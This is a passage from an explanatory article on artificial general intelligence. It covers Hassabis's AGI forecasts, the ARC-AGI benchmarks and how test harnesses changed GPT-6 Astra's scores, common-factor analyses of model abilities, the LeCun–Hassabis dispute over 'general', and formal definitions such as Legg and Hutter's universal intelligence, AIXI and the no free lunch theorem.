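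The 2010 plan had a rough schedule. Hassabis told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the founders had thought of DeepMind as a twenty-year project, which would finish in 2030. His forecast at Stanford agreed with that schedule, but his October forecast is a year or two earlier, so the schedule doesn't explain it. At Stanford he had said that AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, became really useful in 2026, and that several technologies he had thought were further off were coming together.

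Hassabis is better placed than most people to make these observations of progress, but he has not publicly derived the new dates from a measured trend, and his own tests for AGI suggest a longer wait. One test is to train a system only on what people knew in about 1910 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In the interview with Manyika, published earlier in 2026, he said the answer was for now "clearly no", and that current systems lacked true creativity and consistency. He considered asking the right question the hardest part of science. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own problems, which would be relevant to whether AI can do this, but OpenAI had not answered *Scientific American*'s question about it. Hassabis has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and economists take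 the technology seriously. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the dates harder to read as plain forecasts.

Hassabis has described the impact of AGI as ten times that of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, and he would like to begin by working with it on the fundamental laws of physics. He thinks most people will see the benefits first in health. Isomorphic planned to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) on the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. If AGI arrived in 2029 and started work on a new drug that year, the drug would reach the market in about 2039 at the average pace Hassabis gave *Fortune*. How much sooner it could arrive would depend on how much AGI could shorten the trials.

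## Language models and the tests of generality, 2020 to 2026

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, whereas a single language model can draft letters, translate, write code and answer legal questions. Its developers do not need to know in advance which of these a user will want. This is the main reason that claims to have built a general problem solver returned after 2020.

Developers train a language model to predict text. The model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A training program then adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. Text covers many subjects, so this training does too. Knowing French helps with predicting the word after "The French for cheese is", and being able to add helps with predicting the end of a worked sum.

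*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers. A user set it a task by writing an instruction or a few examples, with the last example left unfinished for the model to complete. The network did not change between tasks. GPT-3 needed a few lines of English for each task, whereas GPS had needed a list of objects, operators and differences for each subject, and EMYCIN had needed months of work with experts.

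GPT-3 could do many kinds of task, but its performance was very uneven. Given a few examples, it added two-digit numbers without a mistake, but it got only about 80 per cent of three-digit sums and 9 per cent of five-digit sums right. People could tell its short news articles from human ones only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. But it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, so it would probably have failed on Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen.

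Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or only recognised tasks from its training. The results were evidence of learning ability in the first case, but only of breadth in the second.

### "Sparks" of general intelligence

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. The researchers concluded that the model could reasonably count as an early, still incomplete version of an AGI system. They defined intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas and learn quickly from experience.

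The researchers made little use of standard tests, because the answers might have been in GPT-4's training data. Instead they invented tasks that were unlikely to be on the web and asked follow-up questions. One task was to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Another was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in scientific papers. The unicorn was crude but recognisable. When the researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, it put the horn on the head, which is some evidence that the model had connected the code with the shape of the animal.

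"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also reported failures. GPT-4 got only 58 per cent of sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right when it had to answer at once, but it did far better when it wrote out the steps.

The main objection was that Bubeck and colleagues had chosen the examples used to support their own conclusion. Other researchers could not repeat the work because they had no access to that version of GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so nobody outside the company could check that the tasks were new. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University complained to the *New York Times* that big companies were using the format of a research paper for public relations. Bubeck and colleagues themselves called their approach subjective and informal. Their examples showed that GPT-4 could do some surprising things, but not how it would do on tasks nobody had tried.

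### Why no list of tasks is long enough

A large standard test, or *benchmark*, avoids the problem of hand-picked examples because every system gets the same tasks and the same scoring. But Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. After walking through its rooms, he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

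Raji and colleagues' main examples were ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, the language test that Mitchell also criticised. ImageNet's creators said it had the most comprehensive coverage of the image world. But according to Raji and colleagues, the designers of such benchmarks mostly chose tasks for convenience rather than deriving them from a theory of what seeing or understanding involves. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and translation had begun competing on shared data with a common referee, which worked well because everyone knew what the task was. "Understanding language" is not so clearly defined, so a GLUE score may not measure general language understanding as intended, a problem known as poor *construct validity*.

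Generality is hard to test partly because nobody has a list of all intellectual tasks from which to draw a random sample. A pollster can question a thousand voters and estimate what the rest think because there is a list of voters to draw from. A model that gets 90 per cent on a thousand tasks might get any score on a thousand tasks of a different kind.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had already proposed measuring learning ability instead of skill. He pointed out that developers can make a program as skilled as they like at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person's skill at chess is a sign that she could learn other things, because she must have learned to play, but a chess program's skill is mostly a sign of its programmers' intelligence. He concluded that a task can demonstrate intelligence only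 if the task is itself to learn a broad range of new skills.

He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Without its various weights, his formula takes the average, over many tasks, of

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The top line is how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered. The bottom line is how much relevant knowledge the system started with and how much practice it needed. If two systems become equally good at an equally unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. Chollet defined these quantities using the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. No procedure can compute that length in every case, for reasons close to Turing's, so a practical test has to stand in for the definition.

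Chollet's measure also leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. An elderly doctor who is slow to learn new software but rarely misses a diagnosis would do badly on Chollet's measure.

### A puzzle about holes

Chollet's practical test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually has two to five solved examples. Each example is a pair of grids of coloured cells, and an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects, and no language or facts about the world.

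One puzzle from the later version, ARC-AGI-2, contains coloured rectangles and other shapes, all with holes in them. The rectangles serve as a key. If the red rectangle has two holes, every shape with two holes turns red. The solver has to notice that the number of holes matters, then produce the whole output grid, cell by cell. Red stands for two holes only in this puzzle, so learning that doesn't help with the next one.

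Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow at first. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score on the test rose only to about 34 per cent. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88 per cent at $20,000 per puzzle. o3 was a *reasoning model*, which works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers.

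These results support Chollet's view that larger networks and more text were not enough. They also count against the conclusion, drawn from the low scores, that language models could never solve such puzzles.

But a high score on ARC-AGI-1 was weaker evidence of intelligence than he had intended. Together, the entries in the 2020 competition had solved 49 per cent of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute-force search. The technology company Cognizant reports in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) that it trained a tiny model on ARC data alone, in about four hours on one chip, and that the model solved about 76 per cent of the public puzzles. That model cannot translate a sentence or write code, so by 2026 a system with almost no breadth could do well on a test of general intelligence.

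ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that combine several rules. In May 2025 the best models scored 3 per cent. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 90.4 per cent.

### What "humans score 100 per cent" means

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, says that people can solve all of ARC-AGI-2. The foundation gave the candidate puzzles to 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved, so the claim is true of people as a group. On the puzzles it kept, Chollet and colleagues found that 66 per cent of people's attempts at a test grid succeeded, so a typical person would score well below 100 per cent.

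A model's score should be read with the same care, because it may come from the developer rather than the foundation. The foundation tests models on puzzles that developers can't see. OpenAI's figure of 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, comes from the company's own table of results.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can prepare a model even for hidden puzzles by having it invent millions of similar ones, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. One clue is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colours correctly in its reasoning when the foundation gave it grids of numbers without saying which colour each number stood for. The model must have been trained on some ARC data, but this does not show how much of its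 score depended on that.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Early levels are easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level on their first try.

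The score depends on the number of moves as well as on winning. For each level, the foundation takes the number of moves that a middling successful human player needed, h, and the number the model took, a. The level score is

(h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above 100 per cent. If the human needed 10 moves and the model took 20, it gets 25 per cent for the level. If it took 100, it would get 1 per cent, though to save money the foundation stops a model at five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that plays the first three as efficiently as the human and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent.

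Readers can easily mistake very low scores on this scale for the share of games won. People also score below 100. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at 48 per cent on the public games, although Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that humans reliably get more than 90 per cent. A player who won every level but took 44 per cent more moves than the baseline would score 48 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but it worked from the official records of play.

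At the launch, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the highest score as 0.37 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation then changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the middling one, and its April revision puts Anthropic's Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent. Scores rose quickly after that:

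| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score on hidden games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |

Alberto wrote in July that if the line on the chart continued, models would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year. One of Astra's two scores reached it in September.

These gains may not reflect better learning in general. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did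 worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

### One model, two scores

Both of Astra's scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test.

The foundation had at first rejected special harnesses, with good reason. A team at Duke University built one for ARC-AGI-3 that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game, but with the same harness the model still scored 0 on another. The Duke team had studied a few of the public games and built what they learned into the software. As with GPS, the high score partly reflected problem-solving that people had done before the program started.

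In July OpenAI raised a different problem, which was that the foundation's software deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again every time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the software deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed one setting to keep the reasoning and another to summarise old material instead of deleting it, which the company calls *compaction*. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text as before.

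Chollet accepted much of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and the foundation published both results that day. With the *Standard harness*, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the *Provider Adapter harness*, it kept its private reasoning and used compaction. The details are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

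| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The better score was also the cheaper one, at about $19,000 for the whole test against $26,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and its results table listed 7.8 per cent for Astra's predecessor, Sol, and 30.2 per cent for Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra had used OpenAI's harness, with two settings changed to match real-world use, and the changes did not specifically target the test. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8 per cent, and acknowledges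 that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the misleading one. Even on the Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol.

The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 shows how much the result depends on memory. With the Standard harness, Astra was like a person who forgets everything after each move except what she has written down. With the adapter, a version of Astra that did no private reasoning beat the version that reasoned as much as possible under the Standard harness. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, since any developer can use the settings and, unlike the Duke harness, they contain no advice about the games. Nor does it show that the harness solved the games, because a summary of old reasoning is useful only if the reasoning was good.

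The adapter gives the closer comparison with people, because the human testers could also remember their earlier moves. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, so it is better for comparing models. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. It will publish both kinds of score from now on.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It also invented an algebra-like shorthand to record objects, positions and planned moves. The foundation called the model a "step-function change" but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, because every game has fixed rules and a definite way to win, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

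No later test had settled the matter by the end of October. According to an EconoTimes article of 28 October, OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of tasks from paid occupations.

### Whether one ability lies behind the scores

If models that do well on one test also do well on others, a single general ability might explain it. The psychologist Charles Spearman made this argument about people in 1904. He noticed that pupils who were good at one school subject tended to be good at the rest, and proposed that a general factor, *g*, contributed to their performance in all of them.

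Researchers have looked for a similar factor in language models. They collect the scores of many models on many tests and calculate how much of the variation a single number per model could reproduce. In 2023 David Ilić did this with 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. In the same year Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted better. The number of factors depends partly on which models and tests are included.

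Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, uses the same regularity to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 1 and the model is two units above the difficulty, it should score 88 per cent. Epoch then finds the values that best fit all the scores it has collected. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models link their tests. This is a sensible way to follow progress over many years, as old tests become too easy. But it can't prove that there is a single ability, because the formula allows each model only one number.

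A strong common factor can also arise without a general ability. A company that spends more on training tends to improve its model at everything it trains for, so the model's scores on different tests can rise together. Similarly, large supermarkets sell more kinds of cheese and more batteries than small ones, so floor area predicts much of what a shop stocks. The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a related objection to Spearman in 1916. He showed that scores could correlate as Spearman had found even if there were no general ability and each test drew on a different mixture of many small abilities.

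Astra's results do not fit easily with the idea of a single ability. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave Astra 61 on its broad Intelligence Index, the same as Sol, even though Astra had scored eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3. A single ability could explain the leap on ARC-AGI-3, since a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score on a test with a steep slope. Astra's lower scores are harder to explain. Artificial Analysis found that it did worse than Sol on customer support for banking, scientific programming and a set of tasks weighted by economic value, whereas a rise in C should have raised the expected score on every test.

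Whether Astra ranks above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also depends on the choice of tasks. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores ten points higher on a set of research-level mathematics problems and eight points lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. A single ability score for each model could not account for both results, unless they arose by chance or from differences in how the companies ran the tests. On the version of the Intelligence Index in use at Astra's launch, Fable 5.1 led by about five points.

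Some of the apparent unevenness in models' abilities comes from the test conditions. In July commentators found it strange that Sol could settle open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8 per cent on simple games. With its memory restored, it scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, not far below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

### Which predictions failed

Several sceptical claims did not last long. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey published in March 2026, compared scores above 90 per cent on tests of knowledge with scores below 20 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and concluded that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are "orthogonal", or independent. By July, Opus 5 had passed 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The inference was weak even in March, because a difference in scores does not show that two abilities are independent. Most people read better than they do algebra,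 but good readers tend to be better at algebra than poor readers are.

The foundation has reported that once a leading model grasps how a game in ARC-AGI-3 works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, the foundation had thought that models might win the games but would need many more moves than people.

In March the foundation also argued that reasoning models do well only where they have enough knowledge of the subject and their answers can be checked exactly during training, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the subject. That claim is still in dispute. The part about models fits the progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work, but the part about people is too strong. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most fail when the rule is about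 letters and numbers, but most succeed when it is about under-age drinking, although the logic is the same.

Raji and colleagues' objection still holds, and it applies to ARC too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, warns that tests like ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The sampling problem remains in a different form, because nobody has a list of all the skills a system might have to learn.

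ARC also tests a narrow kind of learning. *PotARCin* (2026) makes clear that "skill acquisition" in ARC means inferring a rule within a single puzzle and does not include learning over a long period. A new employee spends months learning how an office works and remembers most of it. Astra's success at a game that takes people about eight minutes is little evidence that it could do the same.

The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and self-improvement in AI systems. The first scores on its next test will probably be low, whatever models can do by then, because the foundation looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't. A low score on such a test shows that models still lack some human abilities, but it can't show how much of human ability they lack or how soon they will gain it.

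## The dispute between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over the word "general"

The ARC tests measure generality against human ability. Yann LeCun thinks this is a mistake because he believes people are not general. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and at the end of 2025 he was leaving Meta after twelve years. In *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, released on 15 December, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". A week later Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

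### What they said

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men. LeCun objected that people say "general intelligence" when they mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion", he said. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough lines of play in memory. He added that computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can. He also recalled a forecast from the 1960s that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. He credited it to Minsky, though it sounds like the one Simon made in 1957.

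Hassabis answered that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning, but wrote that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) as approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

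Elon Musk posted "Demis is right", without giving an argument. LeCun's answer was more conciliatory than his interview. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that he called the disagreement largely semantic and conceded that the brain is in theory Turing complete, meaning it could carry out any computation a computer can. But he said it is very inefficient at most computations and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

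By then Hassabis had accepted LeCun's main factual point, that real systems specialise, and LeCun had accepted Hassabis's, that a brain without limits could compute anything. They still disagreed about whether "general" should describe what a system could do with unlimited resources or what it can do with the resources it has.

### Counting the functions a brain can hold

LeCun often makes his point about functions with an example from vision. Suppose the eye sends the brain a million signals, each on or off, and the brain has to detect whether some pattern is present. A rule for doing this, called a Boolean function, assigns "yes" or "no" to every possible combination of signals.

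Two signals have four combinations, so 2⁴ = 16 rules are possible. Three signals have eight combinations and allow 256 rules. In general, n signals allow 2^(2^n) rules. For a million signals, the number of combinations has 301,030 digits, and the number of rules is 2 raised to the number of combinations.

A brain can hold only a tiny fraction of these rules. Suppose it has a hundred trillion connections and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. A complete description of the brain then takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so there can be at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains. That exponent has 16 digits, compared with 301,030 digits for the exponent in the number of rules.

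The count is correct, but by this standard no physical object could be general. Even if every atom in the observable universe stored one bit, the exponent would have only about 80 digits. The argument therefore does not separate people from machines, or a future AGI from a thermostat. Almost all of the missing rules are also useless, because they have no pattern. The only way to describe one is to list its answers, and after a billion examples a learner would still know nothing about the next case. Chess is a better example for LeCun, because people care about it and are still bad at it.

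Hassabis's claim is also hard to defend if taken literally, because learning usually means working out the rule from experience, and no program can do that for everything computable. A system might instead "learn" a computation by being told each step, but in that sense a patient person with unlimited paper can learn anything computable, and so can a computer from the 1950s.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a simple proof of this in 1963. For any program that reads a series of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit, you can build a series by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. A computer can generate this series, so it is computable, but the program gets every digit wrong, however many digits it has read and however much memory it has. A different program could predict the series, but the same method would produce another series that that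 program would always get wrong.

In his post on X, Hassabis may only have meant that brains can learn a very wide range of things, which hardly anyone would deny. But saying how wide that range is requires deciding which tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

### Universal intelligence as a formula

The best-known attempt to do this came from Hassabis's own co-founder. In 2007, three years before DeepMind began, Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published *Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence*. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as

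Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses an action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
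- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. This length, the *Kolmogorov complexity*, is low for an environment with simple rules and high for one with many exceptions.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, which keeps the infinite sum from growing without limit.
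- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that did perfectly in the simplest one and earned nothing elsewhere would score 0.125. An agent that failed in the simplest one but did perfectly in the other two would score about 0.032. Succeeding in more environments raises the score, but success in a simple environment can outweigh success in several complicated ones.

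Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a more lenient standard than LeCun's count. LeCun counts every function once, so the patternless ones far outnumber the rest. Legg and Hutter include all computable environments but give the patternless ones almost no weight. Hassabis was right that LeCun had held people to a standard that nobody should expect of a general intelligence, although LeCun's standard was even stricter than universal intelligence.

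### A perfect agent that no computer can run

Hutter had already described the agent that would get the highest possible score. He called it AIXI. At each step AIXI does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its environment, and discards those that conflict with what it has observed.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight, which halves with every extra bit of length.
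3. For each action it could take, it works out the future rewards under each program, assuming that it will also choose well later.
4. It takes the action with the highest weighted average.

If AIXI has observed the digits 010101, the program "repeat 01 for ever" fits them. So does "repeat 01 a thousand times, then print only 1s", but AIXI gives this program less weight because it is longer. AIXI therefore predicts that the simple pattern will continue, but still assigns some probability to the alternative. It needs no knowledge of any particular subject, which makes it an unusually pure example of a general problem solver.

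No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next observation. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can reliably identify these programs. For the same reason, no algorithm can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score either.

Hutter also designed a limited version that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a fixed time. Each bit added to the maximum length still doubles the work. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is about the length of a dozen typed letters. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues got a much rougher approximation to learn noughts and crosses and a simplified version of Pac-Man.

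Another difficulty, which more computing power would not remove, is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A chess program can be very short in a language with a built-in command for chess. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore needs a *reference machine*, a universal computer whose language they use to measure every program's length.

A fixed program can translate between two such languages. If that program is 100 bits long, changing the reference machine changes any environment's complexity by at most about 100 bits, which can still change the environment's weight by a factor of 10^30. When a system only has to predict a series of digits, enough data will correct for a bad choice of machine. An agent that acts may never get that data, because its actions partly determine what it sees.

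Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI perform poorly. They constructed a machine that favours programs describing a world in which any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI based on that machine follows the routine, however poor it is, and so never discovers that departing from it doesn't have this effect. They also proved that for any computable agent there is some reference machine on which it gets nearly the highest possible score, and concluded that the measure was entirely subjective. Some reference machines can still be more sensible than others, but a person has to choose one because the formula provides no basis for the choice.

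### No free lunch

Hassabis mentioned the *no free lunch* theorem when he admitted that practical systems must specialise. People often cite the theorem as proof that general intelligence is impossible. A puzzle with three boxes shows what the theorem actually proves.

Each box contains either a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements. You have to find a 1 by opening as few boxes as you can. If you leave out the arrangement with no 1 in it, seven remain. This is how many boxes you would open in two different orders:

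| Contents of boxes 1, 2 and 3 | Opening 1, then 2, then 3 | Opening 3, then 2, then 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 |

Both orders take 11/7 openings on average, or about 1.57, and so do the other four. Choosing the next box based on what you have found doesn't help, because until you finish you have found only 0s. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that the same holds for search in general. If every possible problem counts equally, any two methods that never look in the same place twice do equally well on average.

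A similar result holds for learning. Suppose you open boxes 1 and 2, find a 0 in each, and have to guess what is in box 3. Two of the eight arrangements fit what you have seen, one with a 0 in box 3 and one with a 1. If all arrangements are equally likely, guessing 0 is no better than guessing 1, and nobody can learn anything about an unopened box from the open ones.

The conclusion depends on that "if". Suppose instead that whoever fills the boxes uses a single 1 and puts it in box 3 eight times out of ten, and in each of the other boxes once in ten. Opening the boxes in the order 3, 1, 2 takes 1.3 openings on average to find it, whereas the order 1, 2, 3 takes 2.7. The first method is better because it fits the pattern in the problems.

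Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Andrew Gordon Wilson, all then at New York University, made this reply in 2023, using the idea of Kolmogorov complexity. Of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. But photographs, English text and weather measurements can be shortened a great deal. Real problems therefore come disproportionately from the small set of possible problems that are simple, and a learner that favours simple patterns can do well on many of them.

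Researchers tested whether neural networks prefer simple, compressible patterns. Networks designed for images also found such patterns in data from seemingly unrelated fields. Language models tended to generate simple sequences, even when they were untrained and their parameters were set at random. This is good evidence that one kind of learner can suit many subjects. Like the no free lunch theorem, it leaves open whether the same learner can match the best specialist in each.

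### Impossible or empty

In January 2026, Majumdar (2026) argued in *The Relativity of AGI* that the phrase "universal problem solver" must describe something impossible or be empty. If it covers every problem, it includes problems that no algorithm can solve, such as the halting problem. If it covers only problems that a machine can solve, "universal" just means competent in a limited field.

The argument refutes slogans such as Hassabis's "meta-solution to any problem", at least when people take "any" literally. But a restricted claim can still be informative. A general hospital does not treat horses, but a patient with a broken wrist or a cough can still tell from its name that it treats people like her. "Every task that people do for pay at a desk" is also a restriction, and a machine that could do all of those tasks would change the world. Majumdar is right that the speaker has to state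 the restriction, and many claims about AGI are vague about it.

His own definition makes the speaker do this. A claim about AGI must name a family of tasks, say how often each kind of task comes up, fix a way of scoring, and set a budget for such things as computing power and time. The system must then satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, adaptation, transfer between tasks and good judgement of its own chances of success. For breadth, the condition is that

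the probability of scoring at least θ on a randomly drawn task is at least 1 − δ.

If the pass mark θ is 70 per cent and the allowed failure rate δ is 0.1, the system must score 70 per cent or better on nine tasks out of ten.

It follows easily that a system can be an AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. Majumdar proves this with two extreme mixes, one containing only a task the system does well and the other only a task it does badly. He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the mix can remove the property, but his proof does not support this. Suppose a system fails 5 per cent of the time and δ is 10 per cent. To make it fail the test, someone would have to replace a little over 5 per cent of the mix with tasks it can't do, which is a modest change but not an arbitrarily small one.

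Another of his results concerns a system that has practised on n tasks drawn at random. On average, the gap between its score on those tasks and its score on new ones is at most

√(2I / n),

where I measures how much the trained system depends on the particular tasks it practised on. If I is 50 and n is 10,000, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Majumdar concludes that when I is small, good results in practice can't reliably show that the system will do well on new tasks. The formula implies the reverse, because the gap shrinks as I gets smaller. The serious difficulty is the one that every benchmark faces, which is how to draw the tasks at random.

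He also argues that no procedure can correctly decide, for every system, whether it is an AGI, and that this applies to a system examining itself. Like Turing's theorem, this rules out a single procedure for all cases, but people might still be able to establish that one particular system meets the definition.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

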